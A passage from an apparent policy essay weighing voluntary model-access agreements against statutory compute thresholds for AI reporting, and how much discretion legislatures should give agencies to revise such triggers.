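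Voluntary agreements involve a similar trade-off. They are a reasonable stopgap for two years, but a poor way to handle reporting for the next twenty. The US government obtained access to unreleased models within months of the June 2026 order, faster than a new statute would probably have allowed. But the arrangement depends on the companies' consent and the president's interest, and it leaves few public records for a later government to learn from.

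Writing a number into a statute is also quicker than leaving the trigger to an agency, and it gives companies certainty. A legislature can reduce the conflict between speed and flexibility by passing the number and the power to revise it in the same law, but it still has to decide how much freedom to give officials. Narrow powers are easier to defend in court in the near term, but only broad powers would let an agency replace the count of operations with another measure if a method like the one Byrnes expects made the count irrelevant.
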